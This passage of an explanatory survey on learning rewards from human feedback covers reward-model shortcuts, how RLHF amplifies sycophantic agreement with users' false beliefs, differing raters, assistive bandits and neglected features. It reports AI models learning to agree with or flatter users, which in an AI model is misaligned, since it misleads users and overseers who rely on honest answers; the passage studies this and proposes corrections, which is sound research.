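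People's own tastes don't explain most of this, because the exaggerated features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices on these pairs but a clearly positive one with the reward models'. The reward models may have learned shortcuts from their training data. For example, when only one response in a training pair used lists or similar formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, possibly for reasons other than the formatting. If every member of an ensemble learns the same shortcut, infomax will miss it, but pairs that differ in a single feature expose it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added such pairs to the training data, with the exaggerated version marked as worse, and reduced the disagreement to 32.5%.

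A learned preference for agreement is harder to remove when the raters really have that preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user states a false belief. They prove that even with unlimited data and a perfectly fitted reward model, the learned reward favours agreement on average whenever the raters' average log-odds favour it.

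A small bias in raters' preferences can produce a much larger bias in the trained policy. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4. If the reference policy agreed with 20% of false beliefs, the trained policy will agree with 65%.

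Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many such prompts. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the best of N answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep the policy from agreeing more than it did before training. In the example, that penalty is 0.2. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they haven't tested how much of RLHF's benefit it preserves.

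They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person may share the false belief. If so, an agent that asks its own users for feedback is more exposed to the bias than one that asks independent raters.

### Raters who differ from one another

Most pipelines treat all feedback as if it came from one person. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three well-known RLHF projects did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons.

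Treating several raters as one person makes an agent overconfident, even if the raters are right on average. Suppose 20 people each give 20 ratings, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and their personal tastes vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. An agent that assumes a single rater calculates a posterior standard deviation of 0.05, when the correct value is 0.12. Another 400 ratings from the same people would barely reduce the correct value, while 400 from 20 new people would bring it down to 0.09. Other errors in the model can make a posterior too wide, as *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows.

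Differences between raters may also remove the benefit of actively selecting questions. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd, none of the methods they tested did better with actively selected questions than with random ones.

Anonymous pairwise answers can't always show that groups exist. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but everyone's second choice is then A instead of B. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind, and says that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify the mix of preferences. In this example, linking several answers from the same person would also distinguish the two populations.

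If raters want the same thing but differ in reliability, an agent can choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) picks the most informative rater one question at a time. Freedman and colleagues' agent plans further ahead, treating each rater as a separate action with its own cost. As in PSPL, each rater has a number β that multiplies the difference in reward, so raters with a high β choose more consistently.

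A less accurate rater is sometimes more useful. Suppose an agent needs to know whether one item is better than another by 3 or by 1. A rater with β = 50 will choose the better item every time in both cases. A rater with β = 1 will choose it 95% of the time if the difference is 3 and 73% of the time if it is 1, so the agent can tell the two cases apart from a few dozen answers.

Freedman and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated system that recommends conferences to a student and can consult three professors. The agent that chose when and whom to ask earned the most reward. An agent that chose only when to ask, and got a random professor, usually failed to identify the best conference. The comparison with simpler methods was less fair, because those methods learned only from the middle professor. That professor has β = 0.01 and so prefers a paper worth 8 to one worth 5 51% of the time.

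The agent can also estimate each rater's reliability, β, instead of assuming it. In simulations, *Users as Annotators* (2025) separated attentive users from casual ones even when it assumed the wrong family of distributions for their reliability. But answers from one rater determine only the product of β and the difference in reward, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predicted answers unchanged. β also measures only consistency, so a rater who always prefers flattery gets a high β. If most raters share that taste, the agent gives an honest rater a low β.

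### People who are still finding out what they like

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Lawrence Chan and colleagues model a person who doesn't know their own preferences yet. The person asks a robot to play one of several slot machines, the robot plays that machine or a different one, and only the person sees the reward.

Suppose an old machine pays 60% of the time and a new one pays 90%. If the new machine fails on its first play, which happens one time in ten, a person who goes only by results so far will ask for the old one from then on. A robot that assumes people choose the better option 73% of the time multiplies its odds in favour of the old machine by e with each request. After ten requests the odds are 22,000 to 1, although the person has learned nothing new. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that always plays the most requested machine can get stuck this way permanently.

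Asking again doesn't help, because the person would sincerely give the same answer. The robot has to provide the missing experience. It can occasionally play each machine regardless of what the person requests, and do this less and less often. The rest of the time, it follows the most common request. If the person most often asks for the machine with the best record, the average loss falls to zero.

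Chan and colleagues also found that a poor learner can be easy to help. A person who repeats a machine after a win and switches after a loss never settles on the best one. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last play won, so the pair can do as well as an optimal player who sees every reward. This works only if the robot knows the person follows that rule.

### Features that the reward leaves out

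A person who teaches a robot by demonstration may pay attention to some aspects of a task and neglect others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who carries coffee carefully around a laptop but thinks little about how close the cup passes to another person. The robot may then become confident that this distance doesn't matter. If its posterior for that feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, the belief carries as much weight as 100 answers with noise of standard deviation 1, and new answers have to outweigh it before the robot can learn the truth.

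Their robot first uses an earlier method to identify which features the demonstrations covered badly. It replaces its belief about those features with a flat prior, keeps what it learned about the well-taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about the badly covered features. The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on it.

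In simulation, the new prior improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the twenty set-ups. In a study with 12 people, the prior and the explanation each improved the result significantly, and they worked better together. People also found the questions easier with an explanation. However, the robot received the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find them itself.

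Explanations can be too narrow. When only one feature was neglected, the simulated gains from explained questions peaked early and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

The method also requires every relevant feature to be on a list of candidates. If the person cares about noise and the robot has no measure of noise, a flat prior can't help. If the options differ in noise, the person's choices will look inconsistent, and the robot may conclude that the person is careless. Repeating a question can distinguish carelessness from a missing feature. If the robot predicts a 50–50 choice and the person gives the same answer ten times out of ten, the chance of that under the robot's model is one in 512 (assuming the person doesn't simply remember their first answer). If all the options are equally noisy, comparing them can't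 reveal the omission.

### Errors that more answers cannot reveal

Bayes' rule shows where the limit lies. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and a set of answers D,

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid D)}{P(h_2\mid D)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid h_1)}{P(D\mid h_2)}$$

If two hypotheses predict the same answers to every question the agent can ask, their likelihood ratio is always 1 and the agent's relative belief in them never changes. For example, no answer can distinguish "B is worth 0.3" from "B is worth 0 and everyone overrates it by 0.3". An agent that gave the second hypothesis no probability at the start will never consider it, and one that gave it 10% will never change that probability relative to the first hypothesis's. The same applies to preferences that people haven't had the chance to form, to groups that anonymous comparisons can't separate, and to features that never vary between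 the options.

When its model of the person is wrong, the agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as a fact-check, the outcome of following the advice, or an objection in the person's own words. People can object more easily if they can see what the agent believes. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question it can ask may include an option that fails to stack the dishes at all, which wrongly suggests that the robot hasn't learned where to stack them. The paper's robot chooses questions that balance gaining information against showing what it has learned, and it learned as quickly as a robot that only sought information.

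For language models, *What's In My Human Feedback?* extracts readable descriptions of the preferences in a dataset and separates those the dataset could measure from those raters expressed. *From Weights to Words* (2026) puts a preference model's inferences into words that people can edit. A developer could use such descriptions to notice that every rater favors flattery. A posterior fitted only to those raters' answers would not identify that preference as a mistake.
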